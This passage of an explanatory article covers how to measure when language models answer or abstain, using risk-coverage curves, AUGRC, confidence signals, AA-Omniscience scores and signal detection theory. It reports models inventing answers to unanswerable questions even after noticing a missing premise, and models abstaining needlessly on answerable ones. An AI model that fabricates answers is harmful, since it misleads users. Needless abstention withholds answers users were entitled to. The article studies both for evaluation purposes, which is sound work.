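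They tested the models on 744 other questions, some answerable and some not. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

| | Answerable questions: right | Unanswerable questions: abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| With the instruction in the prompt, no training | 90.3% | 74.8% |
| After training on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| After training on the same problem with the missing rate restored | 90.3% | 45.8% |

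The last row shows that the missing information mattered, rather than the extra training itself. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3.5 points, nearly all because needless abstentions rose from 0% to 3.2%. The model was still about as good at solving problems, but it abstained more readily. Before the training, it could already detect missing information, but even when it identified a missing premise in its written reasoning, it still invented an answer more than two times out of five.

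The right amount of training can be hard to find. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had an overall accuracy of 80.4% after four updates but only 73.1% after ten. Li and Gu studied questions that nobody could answer as written, not questions about facts a model doesn't know. Still, their result suggests that a minor change in training could noticeably alter how often a model abstains, and therefore its accuracy, from one release to the next.

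Teaching a model to follow a stated threshold appears to be harder than making it abstain more. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which was not in the training, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 50%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, this version answered 93% of the questions at the 75% threshold.

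### When an open rubric is useful

Open rubrics could work as an incentive even if current models don't follow them. If benchmarks stated penalties for wrong answers and applied them, a developer could raise a model's score by teaching it to abstain at the right times. Poor compliance today would then be a reason to adopt open rubrics. The fragility of Moon's trained models suggests that the incentive could still fail if developers trained models on one standard wording.

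Using the rubric to separate knowledge from readiness is more demanding, because the evaluator has to know how the model responded to the rule. This is easiest when the stated penalty is zero, since the model only has to stop abstaining and the evaluator can count the abstentions that remain. The reversal of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini requires only a zero penalty. With a higher penalty, the evaluator can't assume that the model's threshold equals the stated one. Moon recommends reporting how often the model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold and which questions it answers.

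Moon's results should not be applied directly to frontier models. The models Moon tested had at most 32 billion parameters, the questions were short and factual, and Moon varied the threshold only in the wording of Kalai and colleagues, with or without the extra line. The frontier models also abstained more as the threshold rose from 50% to 90% in otherwise identical prompts, so the mention of abstaining can't explain that increase. No published test has examined whether frontier models' decisions on individual questions are monotonic, or what these models do when the prompt supplies the probability. So far, their rising abstention shows that the stated number has some effect, but not that they are comparing it with their chance of being right.

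Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so in ordinary use a model has to judge for itself how bad a mistake would be. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for usually does little harm, while a wrong figure for an elevator's weight limit could be dangerous. A test with an open rubric doesn't measure that judgement, so an evaluator who wants to know how readily a model answers ordinary users still needs to run the test without stating a rule.

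## Measuring accuracy at different rates of answering

An open rubric relies on the model to apply the threshold, and current models do this loosely at best. An evaluator can avoid this problem with *selective prediction*, which involves getting an answer to every question, ranking the answers by confidence, and keeping only the top share. Varying that share shows how accurate the model is at any coverage.

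### Drawing the curve

The procedure has four steps:

1. Get an answer to every question, which usually requires a forced pass.
2. Give each answer a confidence score, such as the probability that the model assigned to its own words.
3. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
4. Starting from the top of the list, calculate the accuracy of the answers so far at each level of coverage.

Researchers plot either this accuracy or the error rate, which they call *risk*, against coverage. Suppose a confidence score sorts model B's 1,000 answers into five groups of 200. (The groups differ slightly from those in the penalty example because they come from a separate score.)

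| Confidence | Right, out of 200 | Coverage so far | Right so far | Accuracy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 194 | 20% | 194 | 97% | 3% |
| High | 162 | 40% | 356 | 89% | 11% |
| Middle | 88 | 60% | 444 | 74% | 26% |
| Low | 36 | 80% | 480 | 60% | 40% |
| Lowest | 20 | 100% | 500 | 50% | 50% |

At the right-hand end of the curve, where every answer counts, accuracy equals B's knowledge, which is 50%. The shape of the curve reflects discrimination. If the confidence score were unrelated to correctness, accuracy would be about 50% at every coverage. If the score ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, accuracy would stay at 100% up to a coverage of 50% and then fall. The threshold determines which point on the curve describes the model's behaviour.

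B's original result, 80% right at 50% coverage, is one point on this curve. The top 500 answers include the 356 right answers from the first two groups and about half of the 88 from the middle group, for a total of 400 right answers. The version of B instructed to answer more readily attempted 75% of the questions and got 64% of those right. The curve gives 63% at that coverage, so the new instruction moved B along nearly the same curve.

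A model's own decisions about when to answer don't have to fall on the curve, because the curve measures how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. If B had got only 350 of the 500 questions it chose to answer right, its accuracy would have been ten percentage points below the curve. The score would then contain information that B's decisions don't reflect. Moon and Wang and colleagues found this kind of gap when they applied thresholds to models' own confidence.

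The left end of the curve is unreliable in small tests. At 2% coverage, B's accuracy is calculated from 20 answers, so a single mistake lowers it by five percentage points.

### From character recognition to neural networks

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the method to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Chow, who worked on character recognition, studied when a system should reject a doubtful case, assuming that its designer knew all the relevant probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener named the risk-coverage trade-off and asked what a system can guarantee when it has to learn from examples. They proved that a system choosing among a finite number of rules can guarantee zero errors on some share of cases, provided one of the rules is perfect. With some larger families of rules, a system can guarantee zero errors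 on certain data only by rejecting every case.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the idea to image recognition. Its method uses labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen target. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the network's top five guesses would omit the right label no more than 2% of the time. The network still classified almost 60% of the images.

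They also noted that a confidence score only has to put the answers in the right order and doesn't need to be a realistic probability. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that a calibrated score can still fail to order the answers. For example, a model that gets half its answers right and gives every one a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to keep.

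### The area under the curve

To compare many models or confidence scores, researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). For *n* answers,

AURC = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(*n*)] / *n*,

where R(*k*) is the error rate among the *k* most confident answers. Lower values are better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the error rate to expect if somebody picks the coverage at random.

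B's area is about 0.22. With the same knowledge, B would have an area of 0.50 if it ranked its answers at random and 0.15 if it ranked them perfectly. But a model that gets 80% of all questions right and ranks its answers at random has an area of 0.20, which is better than B's even though the model's confidence is unrelated to which answers are right. The area therefore depends on both knowledge and ranking quality, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) also notes.

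One attempted remedy is to subtract the area for a perfect ranking, leaving the "excess" area. The excess area still depends on how much the model knows. Random rankings should all get the same score for ranking quality, but their excess area is 0.35 for a model that gets 50% right and 0.18 for one that gets 80% right. Rescaling the area so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1 fixes this particular problem.

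In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) identified another problem, which rescaling doesn't fix. A mistake at the top of the list makes the error rate 100% at the first step, 50% at the second and 33% at the third. In a list of 1,000 answers, it adds about 11 times as much to the area as a mistake in the middle. In one image test, the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking got the better area score, because the other method had made a few very confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or had the wrong label. Wrong reference answers could distort a test of language models in the same way.

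Their alternative, the AUGRC, counts the mistakes at each coverage as a share of all questions instead of only those answered. A mistake at the top then counts about twice as much as one in the middle. The measure also splits into two parts:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *acc* × (1 − *acc*) + ½(1 − *acc*)².

Here *acc* is accuracy at full coverage, which measures the model's knowledge. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For B these are 0.50 and 0.88, so the AUGRC is 0.030 + 0.125 = 0.155. The second term would remain even with a perfect ranking, so about four fifths of B's total comes from gaps in its knowledge. The first term is the penalty for imperfect ranking, but it also depends on *acc*. An evaluator who wants to compare ranking quality alone should use the AUROC and report *acc* alongside it.

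Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. The older measures are still in use. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* uses the plain area as its main measure, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses the excess area, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) includes a rescaled version among many other measures. Some researchers plot accuracy instead of risk, so higher values are better. *Operadic consistency* (2026) notes that the area for a random ranking then equals the model's accuracy, which makes it easy to see that the area depends on what the model knows.

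### Comparing models at matched coverage

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. An evaluator should compare the two at the same coverage to find out which abstains better.

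Model A answers 90% of its questions and gets 44% of those right. Keeping the most confident 90% of B's answers gives 490 right out of 900, or 54%. At the same coverage, B is ten points ahead, far less than the 36-point gap between their accuracies on attempted questions (44% and 80%). The evaluator needs a curve for only one of the models, because they can read its accuracy at the other's coverage.

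The ten-point gap could come from knowledge, from the choice of which answers to withhold, or from both. Zhang and colleagues derived an exact way to separate these. For a model whose answers stay the same, the formula is

risk = *r*₀/*c* − *G* × (1 − *c*)/*c*,

where *r*₀ is the error rate at full coverage, *c* is the coverage and *G* is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. At 90% coverage, both models withhold 100 answers, 90 of them wrong, so *G* is 0.9 for both. The risk is 0.59/0.9 − 0.1 = 56% for A and 0.50/0.9 − 0.1 = 46% for B. The whole gap comes from knowledge. However, A's discrimination is not necessarily as good as B's, because A had more wrong answers to begin with. A hundred withheld at random would include about 59 wrong answers for A and 50 for B.

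Zhang and colleagues used the full formula, which has another term for answers that training changes, to study TruthRL. This method trains a model to answer or abstain by giving it one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and minus one for a wrong answer. They compared it with the original model at matched coverage, using a confidence score to decide which of the original's answers to withhold. These are averages over three models and three sets of factual questions:

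| Method | Withheld answers that would have been wrong |
|---|---|
| Original model, ranked by token probability | 59.5% |
| Original model, ranked by agreement across samples | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

With the better confidence score, the original model was as good as TruthRL at choosing which answers to withhold. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. It corrected more answers than it made wrong, for a net gain equal to 5.1% of the questions attempted. A lower error rate after abstention training is therefore not good evidence that the model has learned when to abstain.

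Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and used a probe of the models' internal activity to decide which answers to withhold. This method's average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's when both answered the same share of questions. It did better than TruthRL in only 17 of the 27 comparisons, so its advantage is modest.

### Choosing a confidence signal

A different confidence score would change the shape of B's curve but not its right-hand end, because all the answers count there. A poorly chosen score therefore distorts the estimate of discrimination but not the estimate of knowledge.

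The signal of a model's confidence that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, which requires only one run. However, not all providers reveal these probabilities, and the probability can be low simply because the same answer could be worded in many ways. A related signal, P(True), is the probability that the model would label its own answer true when shown it.

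The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works with any model. Stated confidence is often too high. This does not by itself change how the answers are ranked, but if a model gives nearly every answer a confidence of 90%, many answers are tied. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) uses an even coarser signal, with four levels based on whether the model keeps or withdraws an answer and whether it bets on it. Such a signal gives at most four points on the curve, and the curve between them depends on how the evaluator breaks ties.

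Measuring agreement across samples takes more computation. The evaluator asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy. This was the better of the two signals in Zhang and colleagues' table. But Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a model that makes the same mistake every time appears confident by this measure.

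Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, compared token probabilities, stated confidence and several other signals on four models and nine datasets. They counted how often each method made the right decision, either giving a right answer or withholding a wrong one. Averaged over the models, token probabilities did so 56% of the time, stated confidence 54%, and their own method, trace inversion, 73%. Trace inversion reconstructs the question from the model's written reasoning alone, and the model should abstain if the reconstruction differs too much from the original question.

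Some of the datasets included unanswerable questions, which favor a method that checks for misread questions. The share of right decisions also depends on each method's threshold, so part of the gap might disappear if the methods answered the same share of questions.

Terven and colleagues compared two signals on the same set of answers, which Qwen3-14B gave to factual questions. One signal was P(True), converted into a realistic probability using labelled examples. The other came from a copy of the model trained to predict whether an answer was right. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, switching from P(True) to the trained copy raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Since the answers were identical, knowledge can't explain the improvement. A looser threshold can't explain it either, because that would normally raise the error rate along with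 coverage.

The result held only partly on NQ-Open, a second dataset, where the trained copy still outscored P(True) but scored lower than abstaining on every question would have. An evaluator should therefore test a trained signal on the kind of questions it will rank.

The choice of signal may matter most at low coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tested signals on function calls, in which a model writes a command for other software to run. Signals adapted to function calls beat the standard versions when the software ran up to half of the calls, but the advantage typically disappeared at higher coverage. When the software ran only the 10% of calls with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy was 93% to 98%, depending on the type of task.

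### What single scores reward

Most benchmarks publish one or two scores for each model instead of a curve. Here are four common ones for the original models A and B:

| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on attempted questions | Right ÷ attempted | 44% | 80% |
| F-score | 2 × right ÷ (attempted + all questions) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Net score | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | −10 | +30 |
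| Hallucination rate | Wrong ÷ (all questions − right) | 83% | 17% |

In the benchmark AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

All four scores favour B, which does have more knowledge and better discrimination than A. But B could also change every one of them by moving along its own curve:

| B's coverage | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted | F-score | Net score | Hallucination rate |
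|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | **97%** | 0.32 | 19 | **1%** |
| 40% | 36% | 89% | 0.51 | **31** | 7% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 0.53 | 30 | 17% |
| 60% | 44% | 74% | **0.56** | 29 | 28% |
| 80% | 48% | 60% | 0.53 | 16 | 62% |
| 100% | **50%** | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |

B's knowledge and discrimination are the same in every row, yet the best coverage (in bold) depends on the score. Accuracy on attempted questions and the hallucination rate favour a model that answers almost nothing. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the net score rises as long as more than half of the added answers are right. The F-score has a lower threshold, which is half its current value. At 40% coverage this threshold is about 25%, so adding the middle group, where 44% of answers are right, raises B's score. Adding the next group, where 18% are right, lowers it.

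The bottom row shows an odd feature of the hallucination rate. A model that answers every question has a rate of 100% even if it makes only one mistake in 1,000 questions, because every question it doesn't get right is one it answers wrongly.

### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to measure knowledge and hallucination together. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it gives no numerical threshold. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the main result is the net score.

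In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), attributed the lower net scores of the most accurate models to their tendency to guess. Caution could make up for a large gap in accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, which implies a net score of about −6, compared with about −10 for GPT-5.

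Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would score zero and rank fourth among the 36 models tested. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy, so scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The figures marked "about" follow from the published ones:

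| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partly right or not attempted | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

These figures don't show which model knows more. Gemini would match Claude's 68% if it could correctly answer about a quarter of the questions in its third row, although Claude might also gain if forced to answer. The figures don't show which model has better discrimination either. If partly right answers count as skipped, Gemini got about 93% right at 63% coverage and Claude got about 76% right at 90% coverage. We can't tell whether Claude would also reach 93% at 63% coverage if it gave only its most confident answers, because the leaderboard gives only one point for each model. Rerunning the skipped questions with an answer required would help show which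 model knows more, and collecting a confidence score for every answer would help compare their discrimination.

Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its overall index of AI models, where accuracy is worth up to 10 points out of 100 and avoiding hallucination is worth up to 5. Reporting the two parts separately is more informative than a net score, but their sum still depends on the threshold. Model B would earn about 8.2 of the 15 points at 40% coverage and 5 points if it answered everything. A model that never answered would also earn 5 points, because its hallucination rate would be zero.

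## Separating discrimination from threshold with signal detection theory

Comparing models by their accuracy curves requires a confidence score for every answer. Signal detection theory can estimate both discrimination and threshold without these scores. It uses a model's decisions to answer or decline, along with its results on a forced pass, in which it must answer every question. The estimates rely on the assumption that the evidence behind the model's decisions follows a particular distribution.

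### Two distributions and a cut-off

The theory describes decisions based on imperfect evidence. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the examples of deciding whether a faint stimulus was present, whether a medical test result indicates disease and whether a defendant is guilty. The evidence can look much the same whichever answer is true, so every cut-off produces some mistakes.

The questions put to a language model that can decline fall into two groups, those it would get right if forced to answer and those it would get wrong. Each question gives the model some amount of evidence that its best answer is right. The theory assumes that this evidence follows a bell curve within each group, with a higher centre for the questions the model would get right. The model answers when the evidence exceeds its cut-off.

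The *hit rate*, H, is the share of the questions it would get right that the model answers. The *false-alarm rate*, FA, is the share of the questions it would get wrong that it answers anyway. Discrimination and threshold are then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)],

where z is the inverse normal function, which also located the cut-offs for the Refusal Index.

To see why, suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with centres at −d′/2 for wrong answers and +d′/2 for right ones, and the cut-off is at c. The share of the curve above the cut-off is Φ(d′/2 − c) for right answers and Φ(−d′/2 − c) for wrong ones. Applying z to these shares gives d′/2 − c and −d′/2 − c, whose difference is d′ and whose sum is −2c. So d′ is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, and c is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them. The model is cautious if c is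 positive and answers readily if c is negative.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400/410 = 0.976 | 500/590 = 0.847 | 0.94 | −1.50 |
| Model B | 400/500 = 0.80 | 100/500 = 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Model B, told to answer more readily | 480/500 = 0.96 | 270/500 = 0.54 | 1.65 | −0.93 |
| B's twin, which skips at random | 250/500 = 0.50 | 250/500 = 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

B passes the invariance check because the instruction to answer more readily moved c by almost a full standard deviation and left d′ nearly the same.

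Used this way, d′ measures how well a model monitors itself, not how much it knows. A model that knew the answers to only 100 of the 1,000 questions would have the same d′ and c as B if it answered 80 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900, but its accuracy would be 8%, compared with 40% for B. This use of d′ is the type-2 form of the theory. In a *type-1* analysis, the experimenter sets the signal, for example by playing a tone or not, and d′ measures ability at the task itself.

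Measuring knowledge therefore still requires the forced pass. Goldsmith (2011) notes in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?* that researchers on both sides of the debate over human memory agree on this.

### How far model A over-answers

The theory can also say where the threshold should be. At a point *x* on the evidence scale, the right-answer curve is e^(d′*x*) times as high as the wrong-answer curve. Multiplying this by *k*/(1 − *k*), where *k* is the model's knowledge, gives the odds that the answer is right. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and a right one earns one point, the model should answer when those odds exceed *L*. The best threshold is therefore

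best c = [ln *L* + ln((1 − *k*)/*k*)] / d′.

With a penalty of one point, ln *L* is zero. For model A, ln(0.59/0.41) is 0.364, and dividing by 0.94 gives a best c of about 0.39. A's actual c is −1.50, almost two standard deviations lower. At the best threshold, A would answer about 334 questions instead of 900 and get about 219 right and 115 wrong. Its net score would rise from −100 to about +104 points, with no change in its knowledge or self-monitoring. A's actual threshold would be best if the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.17 points.

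B would get half of all questions right if forced to answer, so its best c under the same penalty is 0, which is where its threshold already is. The formula also shows that no single c is right for every test, because a model should be more cautious on subjects it knows less about.

### Exams with penalties

*A Little Bias Goes a Long Way* (Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo, 2013) describes a one-pass procedure that Higham devised for the exam study in *No Special K!*. Test-takers answer every question and mark each answer "go for points" or "guess". Answers marked "go for points" earn points or penalties, and answers marked "guess" don't affect the score. This supplies all four counts, and Higham found that the results were very similar to those from two passes. A language model could take a test in the same way, so its answers could not change between passes. However, it might still answer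 differently than it would if it were free to say nothing.

Higham calculated a bias profile, which is the score a person would get at every rate of skipping, from the person's knowledge, d′ and the penalty. For example, with a d′ of 1.25 and a penalty of one point, somebody who knows half the answers should skip 50% of the questions, while somebody who knows 85% should skip 5%.

Higham and Arnold (2007), in *How many questions should I answer?*, calculated these profiles for students taking three psychology exams. On average, the students should have skipped 10% of the questions, but they skipped 25%. Model A makes the opposite mistake, skipping 10% when it should skip about 67%. A small bonus for right answers in the "guess" category may partly explain the students' caution, although Higham had found similar caution without a bonus. Seeing their scores from earlier exams did not make the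 students less cautious. People's scores improved when Arnold and colleagues instead told them how many answers to withhold and had them re-sort their answers.

Higham and Arnold also found that the higher-scoring students monitored their knowledge best. Knowledge and discrimination can therefore be correlated in practice, even though the formulas treat them as separate. An evaluator should not count a high d′ as a separate strength in a model that also knows a lot.

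### Testing the know-or-guess assumption

An evaluator can test the know-or-guess assumption behind exam penalties with a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which plots hits against false alarms as the threshold varies. The evaluator gets the points from confidence ratings, first counting only the most confident answers as given, then adding the next level, and so on until every answer counts.

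The earlier model knows 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses on the rest, for a total of 700 right and 300 wrong. If it gives only the answers it knows, its hit rate is 600/700, or 0.86, and it has no false alarms. Nothing distinguishes its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones, so as it gives more guesses, hits and false alarms rise in a fixed proportion. If it gives half of its guesses, the hit rate is 0.93 and the false-alarm rate is 0.50. With the false-alarm rate as the first coordinate, the know-or-guess assumption therefore predicts a straight line from (0, 0.86) to (1, 1). The assumption of two overlapping bell curves predicts a bowed line that starts at (0, 0).

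Higham collected confidence ratings on SAT questions and concluded from the ROC curves that the know-or-guess model was inadequate. A model with two normal distributions of equal variance described the answers better. This is further evidence that people can partly tell which of their uncertain answers are right, and it supports using d′ for human exam-takers.

### When the two distributions have different spreads

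The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for right and wrong answers. When it isn't, d′ depends on the threshold. The five confidence groups used to draw model B's accuracy curve show the problem:

| Answers B gives | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 20% | 0.388 | 0.012 | 1.97 |
| Most confident 40% | 0.712 | 0.088 | 1.91 |
| Most confident 60% | 0.888 | 0.312 | 1.71 |
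| Most confident 80% | 0.960 | 0.640 | 1.39 |

The answers and the confidence score are the same in every row, and only the threshold moves, yet d′ falls by almost a third.

To diagnose this, the evaluator plots z(H) against z(FA). Normal distributions produce a straight line, and its slope, *s*, is the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by the standard deviation for right ones. B's slope is about 0.78, so its evidence varies more for right answers than for wrong ones. An adjusted measure takes the slope into account:

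d_a = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [z(H) − *s* × z(FA)].

For B, this stays between 1.64 and 1.80 in all four rows. Another option is the area under the ROC curve, the AUROC in the AUGRC formula, which requires no threshold and no assumption about the shape of the distributions. B's area is 0.88. With equal variances, the area would be Φ(d′/√2), which also gives 0.88 for B's original d′ of 1.68.

Both remedies need several points on the curve. When a test provides only one, unequal variances can distort comparisons between models with different thresholds. The published rates from FinCutBench, the test of recent financial facts, are a real example. If the answers the models gave freely would have stayed the same when forced, the rates imply these values:

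| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.07 | 0.001 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Astra seems to have the best discrimination, but its d′ is based on only about three wrong answers in 5,400 replies. The models with higher thresholds also tend to have a higher d′, and a slope below 1 would produce this pattern even if their discrimination were equal. A slope of 0.78 would account for about half the d′ gap between Astra and Terra, and a slope of about 0.6 for all of it. Because the questions were multiple-choice, lucky guesses probably lower every d′ in the table.

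### Why temperature is not a threshold

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) measured slopes of about 0.6 in language models while testing whether a model's temperature works like a threshold. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. It changes how the model converts its scores for each word into probabilities but not the scores themselves, much as a payment scheme changes how a person acts on evidence but not the evidence. Cacioli therefore predicted, before collecting any data, that raising the temperature would move c but not change discrimination.

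The experiment used a chat version of Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3 8B: a chat version and the base model, which had no training to follow instructions. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The measure of evidence was the average log-probability of the words in each answer. These are the results for the base model on trivia questions:

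| Temperature | Right | Area under the ROC curve | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.2% | 0.751 | −2.51 |
| 1.0 | not listed | 0.836 | −1.92 |
| 2.0 | 33.6% | 0.857 | −1.43 |

The threshold moved as predicted, but discrimination also rose. Across the three models and two sets of questions, the area increased by 0.071 to 0.146, far more than the 0.016 that Cacioli had allowed for. Accuracy fell in every case, so the models had not gained knowledge.

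The invariance check failed because temperature changes the answers. Koriat and Goldsmith's students kept nearly all of their answers from one phase to the next, but a model writes different answers at a temperature of 2 than at 0.1, so the sets of right and wrong answers also differ. Cacioli attributes the larger area to the way temperature spreads out the log-probabilities. The area may also be larger partly because a high temperature adds wrong answers made of unlikely words, which are easy to detect from their low probability. The result is not evidence against d′ or the area as measures of discrimination, because temperature changed more than readiness to answer. An evaluator can vary only the threshold by collecting the answers once and then moving the cut-off.

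The change in c is also hard to interpret. The models could not decline to answer in this experiment, so the threshold was a fixed point on the log-probability scale and not a decision by the model. If a higher temperature lowered the log-probabilities of all the answers, c would rise just as it would if the threshold had become stricter.

Goldsmith raises the same problem for people. Suppose model B became more confident in everything, moving both of its bell curves up by half a standard deviation while its cut-off stayed the same. Its hit rate would rise from 0.80 to 0.91 and its false-alarm rate from 0.20 to 0.37. Its d′ would not change, but its c would fall from 0 to −0.5, as if B had become more willing to take risks. Koriat and Goldsmith's method avoids this mistake because it estimates the cut-off from stated confidence, but it introduces a different error if people start using the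 confidence scale differently. The distinction affects how to fix a language model, since an overconfident model needs better estimates of its chances of being right and a reckless one needs a stricter cut-off.

Changing the prompt worked no better in Cacioli's experiment. A prompt that urged caution made the two chat models decline 8% and 11% of the questions, but it lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25 and barely moved c. Cacioli suggests that the prompt disrupted the models' processing.

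All the slopes were below 1. At a temperature of 1, they were between 0.54 and 0.63 for the chat models and between 0.78 and 0.84 for the base model. In human recognition memory, the slope is typically about 0.80. One explanation is that a model's right answers range from facts it has stored firmly to facts it can barely retrieve, so the evidence for them varies widely.

The unequal-variance model still assumes that both distributions are normal, and the chat models seem to violate that assumption. On trivia questions at a temperature of 1, d_a was 1.97 for Mistral and 1.39 for Llama 3's chat version, so Cacioli considered Mistral the better discriminator. But Mistral had the smaller area under the ROC curve, 0.713 compared with 0.773. If the distributions were normal, a d_a of 1.97 would imply an area of 0.92. Cacioli warns that Mistral's d_a depends on how the analysis groups the log-probabilities,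 but even the lower estimates from another grouping, 1.45 to 1.59, would imply an area of at least 0.85. For the base model, the d_a of 1.45 implies an area of 0.85, close to the measured 0.836. An evaluator who reports only d_a could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

### Telling a model what to expect

A better test of invariance keeps the material fixed. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. With AI texts as the signal, this is a type-1 analysis, in which each text stays in its group whatever the model replies. Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with versions further trained as assistants, and estimated discrimination from the probabilities they gave to the two possible answers.

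To move the threshold, Laubrock added a sentence stating that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share changed c by an average of 1.19 and d′ by 0.14. Many of these comparisons are weak tests of the effect on c, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer and c could hardly change. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, c shifted reliably every time, while d′ shifted reliably in three and changed by 0.10 on average.

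Signal detection theory therefore approximately passes the check. Because d′ still drifts somewhat, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two models could come from the prompts, so Laubrock compared models only on identical prompts.

The models also shifted by the wrong amount. Somebody who fully trusted the stated shares would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text when the share went from 20% to 80%. The base models raised it by 0.18 to 1.40 on average. After further training, five of the six models overshot, with shifts of 3.67 to 10.93. As with stated penalties, information in the prompt can move a model's threshold without setting it correctly.

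Some of the d′ values were negative. Qwen3 8B, for example, scored −1.01 on newspaper articles after further training. A tendency to say "human" can't cause this, because it affects all texts alike. The model must have treated typical features of human writing as signs of AI. The texts contained enough information to tell them apart, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated them almost perfectly. Plain accuracy would have hidden the problem, because many of the models gave the same answer to nearly every text.

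Swapping the order of the two options in the question changed c by 0.78 on average. OLMo 2's base model called 89% of the short chat messages AI-written with one order and none of them with the other. A single value of c therefore describes a model together with a prompt, and part of it may be unrelated to caution.

### Comparing thresholds across tests

The value of c also depends on the mix of questions, because the formula measures it from the midpoint between the two distributions. Suppose an evaluator replaces the 500 questions that B gets wrong with 500 others that it also gets wrong, but for which its evidence is one standard deviation weaker. B's cut-off stays the same, but its false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 3%, its d′ rises by 1, and its c rises from 0 to 0.5, which makes B look more cautious. A c of 0.5 on one benchmark and 0 on another is therefore not evidence that a model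 was more cautious on the first.

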